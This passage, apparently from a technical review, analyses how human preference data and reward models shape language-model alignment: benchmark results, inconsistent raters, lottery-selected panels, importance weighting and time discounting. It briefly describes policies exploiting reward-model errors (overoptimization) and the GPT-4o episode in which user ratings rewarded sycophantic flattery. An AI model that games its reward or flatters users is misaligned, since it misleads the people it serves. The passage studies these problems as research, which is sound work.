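Zhou and Li (2026) tested this ability in *RMGAP*. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models wrote four responses in styles that varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. A reward model had to give the matching response the highest score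 for each prompt.

The best of the 24 reward models, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that ranked all four responses at once, succeeded 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A specialized Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters was almost as accurate, at 49.16%, and much more consistent. It ranked the four responses in the same order across three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the larger model.

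These results show that reward models often miss even explicit preferences, but not how well they would handle preferences that users leave unstated, which is the harder problem when the judges change. Language models wrote all the responses and the tailored prompts, and the benchmark treats the response that inspired a prompt as the right answer. Zhou and Li filtered the examples with other language models and inspected a fifth of them by hand, but actual users might sometimes prefer one of the other three responses.

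### Judges who contradict themselves

These comparisons all assume that each judge has a preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. Political scientists found in the 1960s that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Survey researchers call answers without an opinion behind them *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues expect both problems to be common in judgments about values, and less common when one response is clearly better.

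Some PRISM participants rated nearly identical prompts and responses more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of these ratings, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

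When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the rest. The researchers take this as evidence that the inconsistency is biased toward leniency and isn't just random error.

Random error could explain at least part of the pattern, though. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50 and so look lenient on clearly harmful prompts, while someone who rates everything near 100 will look consistent. Removing people at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency probably accounts for less than the full 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting judgments this way produces better reward models.

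One objection is that some raters weren't paying attention, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Another objection is that statistical models of preference can already allow for unreliable judges. The researchers agree but argue that the remedies differ, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a preference formed on the spot may contain some.

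These findings complicate any attempt to measure judgment shift, because two pools can disagree even when their underlying preferences are the same. Suppose all labelers have the same preference on every pair, but each reports the wrong one at random a sixth of the time. Two labelers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 \approx 72\%$$

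of comparisons. That is the rate at which OpenAI's summarization labelers agreed with each other. Their agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether they had different tastes or made occasional mistakes.

A developer can check whether two pools of judges really differ or are just inconsistent by showing some pairs to the same judges twice. If people disagree with their own earlier choices about as often as they disagree with the other pool, there is little evidence of a shift. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so the evidence that they differed on principle comes from their interviews and from how lopsided their ratings were. If people have no preference between two responses, a pool will split about evenly over many judgments, and there is no correct ranking for a reward model to learn.

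Asking a judge the same question repeatedly can't detect every problem. One judge may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, so both can be consistent while applying different criteria. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement without changing the judges.

### Whose judgment is the target?

A stable difference between two pools still doesn't show which one is right. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends on what role the judges are supposed to play:

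- In the *extension* model, they apply the designers' views to more cases than the designers could judge themselves.
- In the *evidence* model, they provide information about something else, which may be a fact or the views of a community.
- In the *authority* model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

The choice between these roles changes what counts as a mismatched pool.

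| Role of the judges | What the developer wants to know or obtain | When the pool is mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | What the designers would choose | The judges depart from the designers' views |
| Evidence about facts | What is true | The judges lack the relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community | What its members prefer | The judges neither represent the community nor know its views |
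| Authority | A legitimate decision | The judges aren't a random, representative group |

OpenAI trained its summarization labelers to agree with its researchers, so they are a good match if their job is to extend the researchers' judgments. Their judgments may be poor evidence of what Reddit users want from a summary, because the training steered them away from their own preferences. The labelers also lack authority in Coyne's sense, since OpenAI didn't choose them to represent anyone.

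The authority model differs most from the statistical definition of judgment shift. Suppose a company's staff happened to make exactly the same choices as a representative group would have. Then $p(b\mid x,y_1,y_2)$ would be the same for both groups, but the staff would still have no standing to decide for the public. No test of a reward model's accuracy could detect that kind of mismatch.

How to interpret disagreement also depends on the judges' role. If judges are extending the designers' views or reporting facts, conflicting answers are a sign that some are wrong. If they represent a varied community, conflict is normal, and removing people who disagree with the majority makes the pool less representative. Filtering out inconsistent judges carries a similar risk. In PluriHarms, it would remove many of the more lenient ratings, which may come from people who really do see harm differently.

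Coyne mainly recommends collecting judgments of different qualities separately. Judging whether a stated medication dosage is correct requires people who know about medicine, and judging whether an expression is offensive requires evidence about the community. A company may reasonably choose its model's tone itself. For politically controversial questions, Coyne favors giving a representative group some authority. Someone must still decide how to weigh the qualities against each other, and Coyne notes that this raises the same question of whose judgment should count.

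The argument is philosophical, so it can't settle which role is right for a particular product, but it does require developers to be specific about the target. In the GPT-4o episode, thumbs-up ratings were reasonable evidence of what users liked at the time but a poor extension of OpenAI's judgment, because its published model guidelines discourage sycophancy.

### Choosing a panel by lottery

If judges should represent a population, a developer has to correct for differences between that population and the people who took part. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow *sortition*, or selection by lottery, from citizens' assemblies. Organizers often add quotas so that the group resembles the population.

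The researchers drew panels from PRISM to represent US adults. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, allowing each category's share of the panel to differ from its share of the US population by up to a tenth of the population share. They applied the quotas for each characteristic separately, so a panel could have the right number of women and of older people but the wrong number of older women. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members, from a pool of 1,394 people.

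Many panels can satisfy such quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm assigns each possible panel a probability of being selected. It first makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. This protects people with rare combinations of characteristics from having almost no chance of selection, and gives people with identical characteristics the same chance.

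Let $\pi_i$ be person $i$'s chance of selection, $k$ the size of the panel, and $L_i(\theta)$ the average DPO loss on that person's comparisons. Sana and colleagues propose two ways to train:

$$L_{\text{hard}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{soft}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

The Hard Panel method draws one panel $S$ and discards everyone else's comparisons. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone's comparisons but weights each person by $\pi_i$, the probability that person $i$ is on the panel. In both, a person's influence doesn't depend on how many comparisons they provided. The hard loss averaged over all possible draws equals the soft loss, but the result of a single Hard Panel run also depends on which panel is drawn.

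Sana and colleagues turned PRISM's ratings into comparisons by pairing responses from the same point in a conversation and treating any difference in score as a preference. They trained pretrained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had no instruction training. For each size, they compared the two panel methods with ordinary DPO on all of PRISM, DPO on PRISM's own representative US sample, and no preference training. All the training runs had the same number of steps, so runs on smaller datasets repeated their data many more times.

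To test the models, the researchers used 75 principles for AI behavior that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. The table covers the 8-billion-parameter models. The last column shows how often a model's answer ranked above another model's answer.

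| Training data | People | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 61.5% |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 53.0% |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 50.1% |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 48.2% |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 37.2% |

The Hard Panel model won 62% of direct comparisons with the model trained on all of PRISM, and the Soft Panel model won 52%. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and Soft Panel's advantage over ordinary training grew with model size.

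Sana and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a representative pool produces a model closer to the public's values. But the difference between Hard Panel and Soft Panel is hard to explain that way, because both methods give each person the same expected influence. The result may have depended on which 145 people the lottery picked. Repetition is another possible explanation, since the models trained on fewer comparisons, each repeated more times, did better. The researchers partly checked this by retraining the Hard Panel and US models for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as those of the other models. The models' ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the Hard Panel model still went through its data about 12 times. Training on data from 145 people chosen at random would have been a more direct test, but it wasn't among the five conditions.

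The panel's membership also makes the demographic explanation less convincing. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the UK. The researchers included people from outside the US because the quotas would have been harder to meet with Americans alone. Yet this mostly foreign panel produced a better model than PRISM's representative US sample did, as judged by a standard that Americans had written.

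The test of Soft Panel against ordinary training is better controlled, because both used the same comparisons for the same number of steps. But Soft Panel both weighted people by their chance of selection and stopped those who had provided more comparisons from having more influence. Either change could account for the small improvement. The automated judge is a further limitation, because GPT-5.2 had to interpret broad principles and may have interpreted them differently from the people who voted for them.

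### What demographic balance leaves uncorrected

Quotas correct only for the characteristics they include, and only to the extent that those characteristics predict people's judgments. The three psychiatrists shared a profession but applied different standards. In the sortition study, an American and a British participant who matched on age, gender, religion and the other listed characteristics had the same chance of selection, even though PRISM found that preferences vary with where people come from. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

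Balancing the judges can also change the mix of prompts. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so giving more weight to older people also gives more weight to questions about elections and travel. An improvement could then come from better-matched topics or from better-matched judgments. Having every judge assess the same prompts and responses would avoid this problem.

A balanced pool doesn't make individual judgments more reliable either. Sana and colleagues counted even a one-point difference on PRISM's 100-point slider as a preference, although participants' scores for nearly identical material often differed by 15 points or more. Some of their comparisons must therefore be noise, and weighting people by demographics doesn't remove it. Demographics also don't help much in identifying inconsistent judges, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological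 traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

A representative pool of annotators can also leave minorities badly served. If 80% of a population prefers one kind of answer and 20% prefers another, a single reward model trained on that pool's judgments favors the majority's answer wherever it can't distinguish the groups. Group-robust training is meant to limit the loss for the worst-served group. Stating the user's preference in the prompt lets one model give different answers to different people.

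Finally, demographic balance doesn't change the question the judges answer. Even a perfectly representative sample of ChatGPT's users, rating responses in the moment, could still have rewarded flattery.

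## Reweighting the source comparisons

Weighting people by their chance of joining a representative panel is one case of importance weighting. Importance weighting lets a developer train for the target task on existing comparisons, as long as they include the kinds of comparisons that the task involves.

### From a source average to a target average

Let $z$ stand for a whole comparison $(x, y_1, y_2, b)$, $p_S(z)$ and $p_T(z)$ for its probability in the source and the target, and $\ell(z)$ for its training loss. The developer wants a low average loss on the target. Multiplying and dividing by $p_S(z)$ turns this into an average over the source:

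$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(z)] = \sum_z p_T(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z p_S(z)\,\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(z)\,\ell(z)], \qquad w(z) = \frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}$$

The ratio $w(z)$ is the *importance weight*. The two averages are equal whether the prompts, the responses or the judgments have shifted, provided that the source covers the target, meaning that $p_S(z)$ is positive wherever $p_T(z)$ is. If the source has no factual prompts, the weighted average leaves them out whatever the other weights are.

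For responses, the condition always holds in theory, because every response has a nonzero probability. But weights can only rescale comparisons that appear in the dataset.

Weights can also correct judgment shift if they depend on which response won. In the earlier example, busy readers preferred the longer response on 30% of open-ended prompts, while the source judges preferred it on 80%. The weighted data match the busy readers' preferences exactly if each open-ended comparison gets a weight of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ when the longer response won and $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$ when it lost. But a developer could only learn the 30% figure by asking some busy readers.

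Developers usually have to estimate the weights because they don't know the two probabilities. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) describes the standard procedure of estimating the ratio from samples of both distributions, then training on the weighted loss. It also notes that no unbiased estimator of the weights is known, so the weighted loss is biased too. Such estimates can still be useful before training, and *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024) uses their distance from 1 to measure how much the training data differ from a small validation set.

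### The cost of large weights

In the length example, open-ended prompts make up 9,000 of the 10,000 source comparisons but only 10% of the target. The weights are $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$ for open-ended prompts and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ for factual ones. These weights change the length-only model's advantage from $1.05$ to $-1.05$, which suits the target.

The cost is a noisier estimate. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted set:

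$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}000\times(1/9)^2 + 1{,}000\times 9^2} \approx 1{,}230$$

Nearly nine tenths of the information is gone, because the 1,000 factual comparisons now carry 90% of the weight.

Importance weights are worth using despite this drawback only when the reward model can't match the judges' preferences everywhere. The reward model that also takes the prompt type as input learns the same two numbers with or without the weights.

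Weights for whole responses can be far larger than 9. Suppose two responses have 50 tokens each, and the target policy gives every token 1.2 times the probability the source model gave it. The weight for the pair is $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million. A few such pairs would outweigh the rest of the dataset.

Developers therefore use less extreme weights. *Clipping* caps each weight at a maximum. *Flattening* raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which pulls it toward 1. *Relative* weights are the ratio of the target distribution to a mixture of the source and target distributions, $p_T/(\alpha p_S + (1-\alpha)p_T)$, and cannot exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. The table shows each method applied to the length example.

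| Weights | Open-ended | Factual | Longer response's advantage | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 10,000 |
| Exact | 0.11 | 9 | −1.05 | 1,230 |
| Relative, with α = 0.9 | 0.12 | 5 | −0.81 | 1,480 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.11 | 3 | −0.62 | 1,760 |
| Flattened, with η = 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 0 | 3,600 |

Each method reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it toward the answer that suits the source. In the last row, the weighted data contain equal amounts of open-ended and factual prompts, so the model learns no preference about length, even though shorter responses suit the target.

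Relative weights can also make training more stable. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a method that learns from the ratio between the densities of preferred and rejected responses. This ratio often diverged during training. The relative version compares preferred responses with a mixture of preferred and rejected ones, which keeps the ratio bounded.

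### Importance-weighted DPO

*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift* applies the technique to DPO when the developer has many source comparisons and a much smaller set of labeled comparisons from the target. Lodkaew and colleagues repeat four steps during training:

1. Run the current policy on comparisons from both sets.
2. Reduce each comparison to one or two numbers. One version uses its DPO loss, and the other uses the implied rewards of its two responses.
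3. Estimate how common those numbers are in the target relative to the source, which gives each source comparison a weight.
4. Update the policy on the weighted DPO loss.

The second step makes the problem manageable because a few hundred examples are enough to estimate whether a loss of 0.4 is more common in the target than in the source, but not to estimate the relative probability of whole texts. The drawback is that comparisons with the same numbers get the same weight. If a comparison about cars and another about cooking both have a loss of 0.4, they are weighted equally even if only one belongs to the target.

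The numbers also depend on the policy. DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implied reward is 0 and every loss is about 0.69. The weights therefore can't separate the source from the target until training has changed the policy.

Lodkaew and colleagues tested the method on three simulated shifts. In each one, the source mixed comparisons that suited the target with others that didn't:

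- **Safety:** The source contained helpful responses, some harmful and some harmless. The target contained only helpful and harmless ones.
- **Subject:** The source combined science and science fiction discussions from SHP, and the target was science.
- **Culture:** The source combined American and Indian judgments from CALI, a dataset about how culture affects what people infer from a text. The target was Indian judgments.

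The method's overall win rate was about 4% higher than ordinary DPO's. The implied rewards separated suitable from unsuitable comparisons more clearly than the loss did. The choice of estimator for the ratio made little difference.

The improvement was smaller in the culture test, possibly because the weights have less to correct there, since comparisons on which Americans and Indians agree are useful for either target. Another possible reason is that judgment shift is harder to detect from the two implied rewards used in the second step. These describe the responses but not which one was preferred, so they reflect a change in judgments only if the pair lists the preferred response first.

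Performance fell as the shift became more severe. A shrinking effective sample size would explain this. If only 5% of 10,000 source comparisons suit the target and the rest are useless, even perfectly weighted data provides only as much information as 500 comparisons.

The test conditions favored weighting, because every source contained some data that exactly matched the target task. The 4% figure is also relative to DPO without weights. A developer who has labeled target comparisons could add them to the training data instead, and the figure doesn't show whether weighting would do better.

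### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Weights are easier to calculate when the shift comes from training the policy. If the starting model wrote the responses being compared, the developer has both that model and the current policy, and can calculate the probability each gives to any response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses these probabilities to weight the original comparisons, and retrains the reward model on them as the policy changes.

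They begin by asking what would happen with unlimited data. Let $\pi_1$ be the starting model and $\pi_i$ the policy at a later point. Ordinary training finds the reward model parameters $\phi^\circ$ that give the lowest average loss on responses from $\pi_1$. To improve $\pi_i$, the developer needs the parameters $\phi^*$ that give the lowest loss on responses from $\pi_i$. By definition,

$$L^{\pi_i}(\phi^\circ) \;\ge\; L^{\pi_i}(\phi^*)$$

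The two losses are equal before the first update and generally differ afterwards. The estimate $\phi^\circ$ is *inconsistent*, meaning that more data from $\pi_1$ won't make it converge to $\phi^*$. Even unlimited comparisons and unlimited training may therefore fail to produce the best policy.

In this argument, overoptimization is a version of the length example, because the reward model is again the best compromise for the wrong mix of data. The argument therefore depends on misspecification, and Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true human reward function is generally outside the model class.

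Since the prompts and the judges stay the same, their probabilities cancel in the importance weight, and only the responses matter:

$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

Ackermann and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with these weights approaches the lowest possible loss on the new policy's responses as the number of comparisons grows. Their upper bound on the error is proportional to the largest weight, so it is of little use when weights are in the millions. They also note that a better reward model doesn't guarantee that the policy will reach its optimum.

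The theory calls for retraining the reward model after every policy update, which would take far too much compute. The practical method works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons, and optimize the policy against it until the policy has generated 100,000 responses.
2. Calculate the weights for the new policy and retrain the reward model on the original comparisons.
3. Make the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty.
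4. Reset the optimizer and PPO's value function, which predicts the reward that the policy will earn, and start the next stage.

The retrained reward model should be most accurate near the current policy, so in the third step the penalty should keep the policy there instead of pulling it back toward $\pi_1$.

Ackermann and colleagues used TL;DR posts and a set of short chatbot requests. In the main experiments, their gold reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used it to judge about 278,000 pairs of responses for training and later to compare each policy's responses with the dataset's reference responses.

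| Task and starting model | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

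The first row is an average over three random seeds, and each of the other rows comes from one run. The 6.9-billion-parameter model used GRPO, a relative of PPO, for its reinforcement learning. With three stages, the method beat PPO in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries but only about 3 points on chat. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to an unusually poor PPO run that scored well below DPO.

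The improvement also holds without the Skywork judge. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training judgments and the final evaluation for Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method adds only modestly to training time because generating responses takes much longer than retraining the reward model. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight A100 chips, compared with 549 for PPO.

### Do the weights explain the improvement?

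The staged method changes several things besides the weights. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on summaries, using Pythia 1B and a single seed.

| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

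Moving the KL reference alone, without any reweighting, gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over PPO, about two thirds. ProRL, a concurrent method from other researchers, resets its reference model in the same way. A weaker penalty doesn't fully explain the benefit, because Ackermann and colleagues tried PPO with different values of $\beta$ and none matched the full method.

That leaves 4.2 points for the retrained reward model. In the main experiment, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-stage method, so part of this difference between two single runs could be chance.

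The flattening setting raises more serious doubts about the weights. In the language model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues combined relative weights with flattening:

$$w = \left(\frac{P_i}{0.9\,P_1 + 0.1\,P_i}\right)^{0.001}$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_i$ are the probabilities of the pair under the starting model and the current policy. The fraction can't exceed 10, so the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001} \approx 1.0023$. A pair's influence therefore rises by at most 0.23%, however much more likely the pair becomes under the current policy.

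Weights can fall further below 1, but only slowly. For a weight of 0.9, the pair has to become about $10^{46}$ times less likely. This is possible for long texts, since a pair with 100 tokens in total would get there if each token became about a third as likely. For a weight of 0.5, the pair would have to become about $10^{301}$ times less likely.

If all the weights lie between 0.9 and 1.0023, the effective sample size is at least 99.7% of the original. Weights this close to equal add very little variance but leave almost all of the bias. In the length example, an exponent of 0.001 would change the longer response's advantage from 1.046 to 1.045, while the correct value for the target is $-1.046$.

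Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the exponent roughly averages the probability ratio over the tokens in a response. But their chatbot responses have 106 tokens each, so averaging over the 212 tokens in a pair would require an exponent of about 0.005, five times the one they used.

Stronger weights didn't help either. In separate two-stage runs without the relative adjustment, win rates were 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If correcting the mix were the main source of the improvement, a thirtyfold change in the exponent should have produced a clearer pattern.

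The remaining gain might come simply from retraining the reward model. A newly trained model makes somewhat different errors, so it may not repeat some of the errors the policy has learned to exploit. Repeating the experiment with an exponent of zero, which makes every weight 1, would test this explanation, but none of the reported settings uses that exponent.

Importance weights do work in a simpler problem. Ackermann and colleagues used exact weights to train a policy whose responses were points on a plane, with a reward model too small to represent the true scores everywhere. The policy came close to the best possible score in three stages, while ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse. With only two dimensions, the starting policy's responses still covered the regions the new policy moved into. In long texts, exact weights are too extreme to use, and flattened ones may be too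 weak to matter. The language model experiments are therefore good evidence for training in stages with a moving reference, but weak evidence for reweighting.

### Weighting pairs in DPO

Weighted preference optimization (WPO; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each pair in DPO's loss by how likely the current policy is to write it. If a developer sampled pairs from the current policy and kept only those already judged in the dataset, each stored pair would appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so WPO uses this product as the pair's weight.

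The raw product would be tiny and erratic for long responses. Zhou and colleagues replace each probability with its average per token. They also correct for the model's confidence, since otherwise a prompt with an obvious answer would receive more weight than an open-ended one. For each response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the weight is

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v\mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

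where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the probability that the model would, on average, give to a token it sampled itself. A response that the policy could have written therefore gets a weight near 1, and a less typical one gets a lower weight.

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback's existing responses and averaged the results over five seeds. A GPT-4 judge compared the models' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the confidence correction, WPO reached only 22.0% on the Mistral model. When the training data also included the model's own responses, WPO's advantage over DPO was 4.1 points for Mistral and 1.6 for Llama.

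Weighting only by the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the preferred response was worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. This fits the finding by Pan and colleagues that a model benefits from training on its own rejected responses, but that preferred responses can usefully come from other sources.

Chat performance sometimes improved while other abilities got worse. In the experiment that included Llama's own responses, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 75.1% after DPO but 66.7% after WPO.

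Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO leaves out the denominator of the importance weight, $\pi_\theta/\pi_1$. If the source model often writes a certain kind of answer, the dataset contains many examples of it, and WPO doesn't weight them down to compensate. Its weights are exact only if the source model was equally likely to write every possible response, which isn't true of any useful model.

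The objection is correct if the goal is to estimate the average loss over everything the policy might write. WPO's thought experiment is narrower, since it covers only pairs already in the dataset and counts each one once. In either case, averaging over tokens makes the weights inexact. WPO is also more practical because it doesn't need the source model's probabilities, which developers rarely have for a dataset like UltraFeedback, with responses from 17 models.

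Ackermann and colleagues concede that WPO is a reasonable choice when the source model is unknown, and they describe its improvement over DPO as consistent. But in their own results, WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings in the earlier table, by up to 3.3 points, and did worse in the other three, by up to 3.1 points.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, keep the denominator and cap the ratio:

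$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\; \epsilon\right)$$

The weights are meant to correct DPO's built-in limit on how far the policy moves. This limit acts like the KL penalty when the pairs come from the current policy. On a fixed dataset, it only limits changes to responses similar to those in the data, so the policy can shift probability toward responses that nobody has judged. In theory, weighting by the exact ratio restores the KL penalty. The cap $\epsilon$ adds some bias but keeps a few pairs from dominating.

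Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR prompts and used a gold reward model to judge the results. When the KL penalty was weak, ordinary DPO and most of the alternatives peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version kept improving or leveled off. A cap of about 2.7 worked best, with a win rate of around 92% against the preferred summaries in the data. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the weighted version won 74.0% of GPT-4's comparisons with the preferred responses, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

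These weights have a much larger effect than the flattened ones in off-policy corrected reward modeling, because they can fall toward zero. The average ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's fell during training. If both responses in a pair become $e^5$ times less likely, the pair's weight drops to $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, and it has almost no effect on the model. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping. The developer doesn't need a validation set to decide when to stop, but the method may help more by ending training on stale pairs than by correcting their mix.

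The formula also assumes that the reference model generated the responses. In HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, other models generated them, so the ratio accounts for the policy's movement during training but not for the initial difference between the reference model and those models. After training on UltraFeedback, the weighted version had a win rate of 6.3% on a standard chat benchmark, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for $\chi$PO, an unweighted method with a stronger penalty.

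### Discounting old judgments

Preferences can change while a dataset is accumulating, for example because new information comes out or a different group of people starts judging. Older comparisons may then give the wrong verdict for today's users. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, handle this by reducing the weight of each comparison according to its age. Their loss, non-stationary DPO, is

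$$L_{\text{NS}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the judgment, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

Discounting older comparisons requires dates but no target data, because it assumes that recent judgments are closer to the target instead of estimating a ratio. With 100 equally large time steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, which Son and colleagues used in several experiments, a comparison loses half its weight every 13 or 14 steps, and the effective sample size is about 39% of the dataset. If nothing has changed over time, the discount discards useful information. It also reduces the weight of old prompts and responses, even if only the judgments are out of date.

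Son and colleagues prove a bound on lost reward for simple policies, in which the score is linear in a fixed set of features. The proof assumes that the total change in preferences is limited, the responses are varied enough and every time step has some data. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons, while typical bounds for fixed preferences shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, instead of four times as much with fixed preferences.

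The experiments trained Llama-2-7B-chat on data with simulated changes in preference. In one, a reward model called PairRM labeled the earlier UltraFeedback comparisons, and another, ArmoRM, labeled the later ones and the test set. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, discounting raised accuracy by as much as 20 points over ordinary DPO. In another experiment, preferences on survey questions moved gradually from those of people in the US to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting reached over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for DPO. Adding the date to the prompt so that the model could learn the change made little difference.

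Discounting produced the largest gains when preferences changed drastically. In the UltraFeedback test, it performed about as well as ordinary DPO when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the comparisons or fewer, and public preferences would rarely reverse on more than that. The two methods also performed equally when nothing changed, which suggests that losing information through discounting did little harm with 10,000 comparisons.

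A developer would also have to choose $\gamma$ without knowing when preferences changed. In the tests based on HH-RLHF, Son and colleagues set it using the known time of the change. In a synthetic test, however, final accuracy was similar for values from 0.5 to 0.9. In the same test, discarding old comparisons worked about as well as discounting them but took more training steps.

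## Adapting with unlabelled data from the target task

Importance-weighted DPO needs some labelled comparisons from the target task. A developer may have none, but usually has prompts from that task, and a language model can write responses to them. These unlabelled examples don't show which responses the target's judges would prefer, so any method that uses them must also rely on an assumption, a few target labels or labels from another model.

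### Making two domains look alike

Wu and Choudhury (2025) assume in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* that good responses have something in common across domains. Their method, DIAL, trains a reward model to use only what the domains share.

The underlying language model turns each prompt and response into an *embedding*, a vector that summarizes the text. Two small networks then take the embedding as input. The *reward head* computes the score, and the *critic* computes a number that helps measure how far apart the source and target embeddings are. Each training step has four parts:

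1. The language model computes embeddings for a batch of labeled source comparisons and unlabeled target responses.
2. The critic learns to give source embeddings higher numbers than target embeddings, while the language model stays fixed.
3. The language model learns to shrink that difference, while the critic stays fixed.
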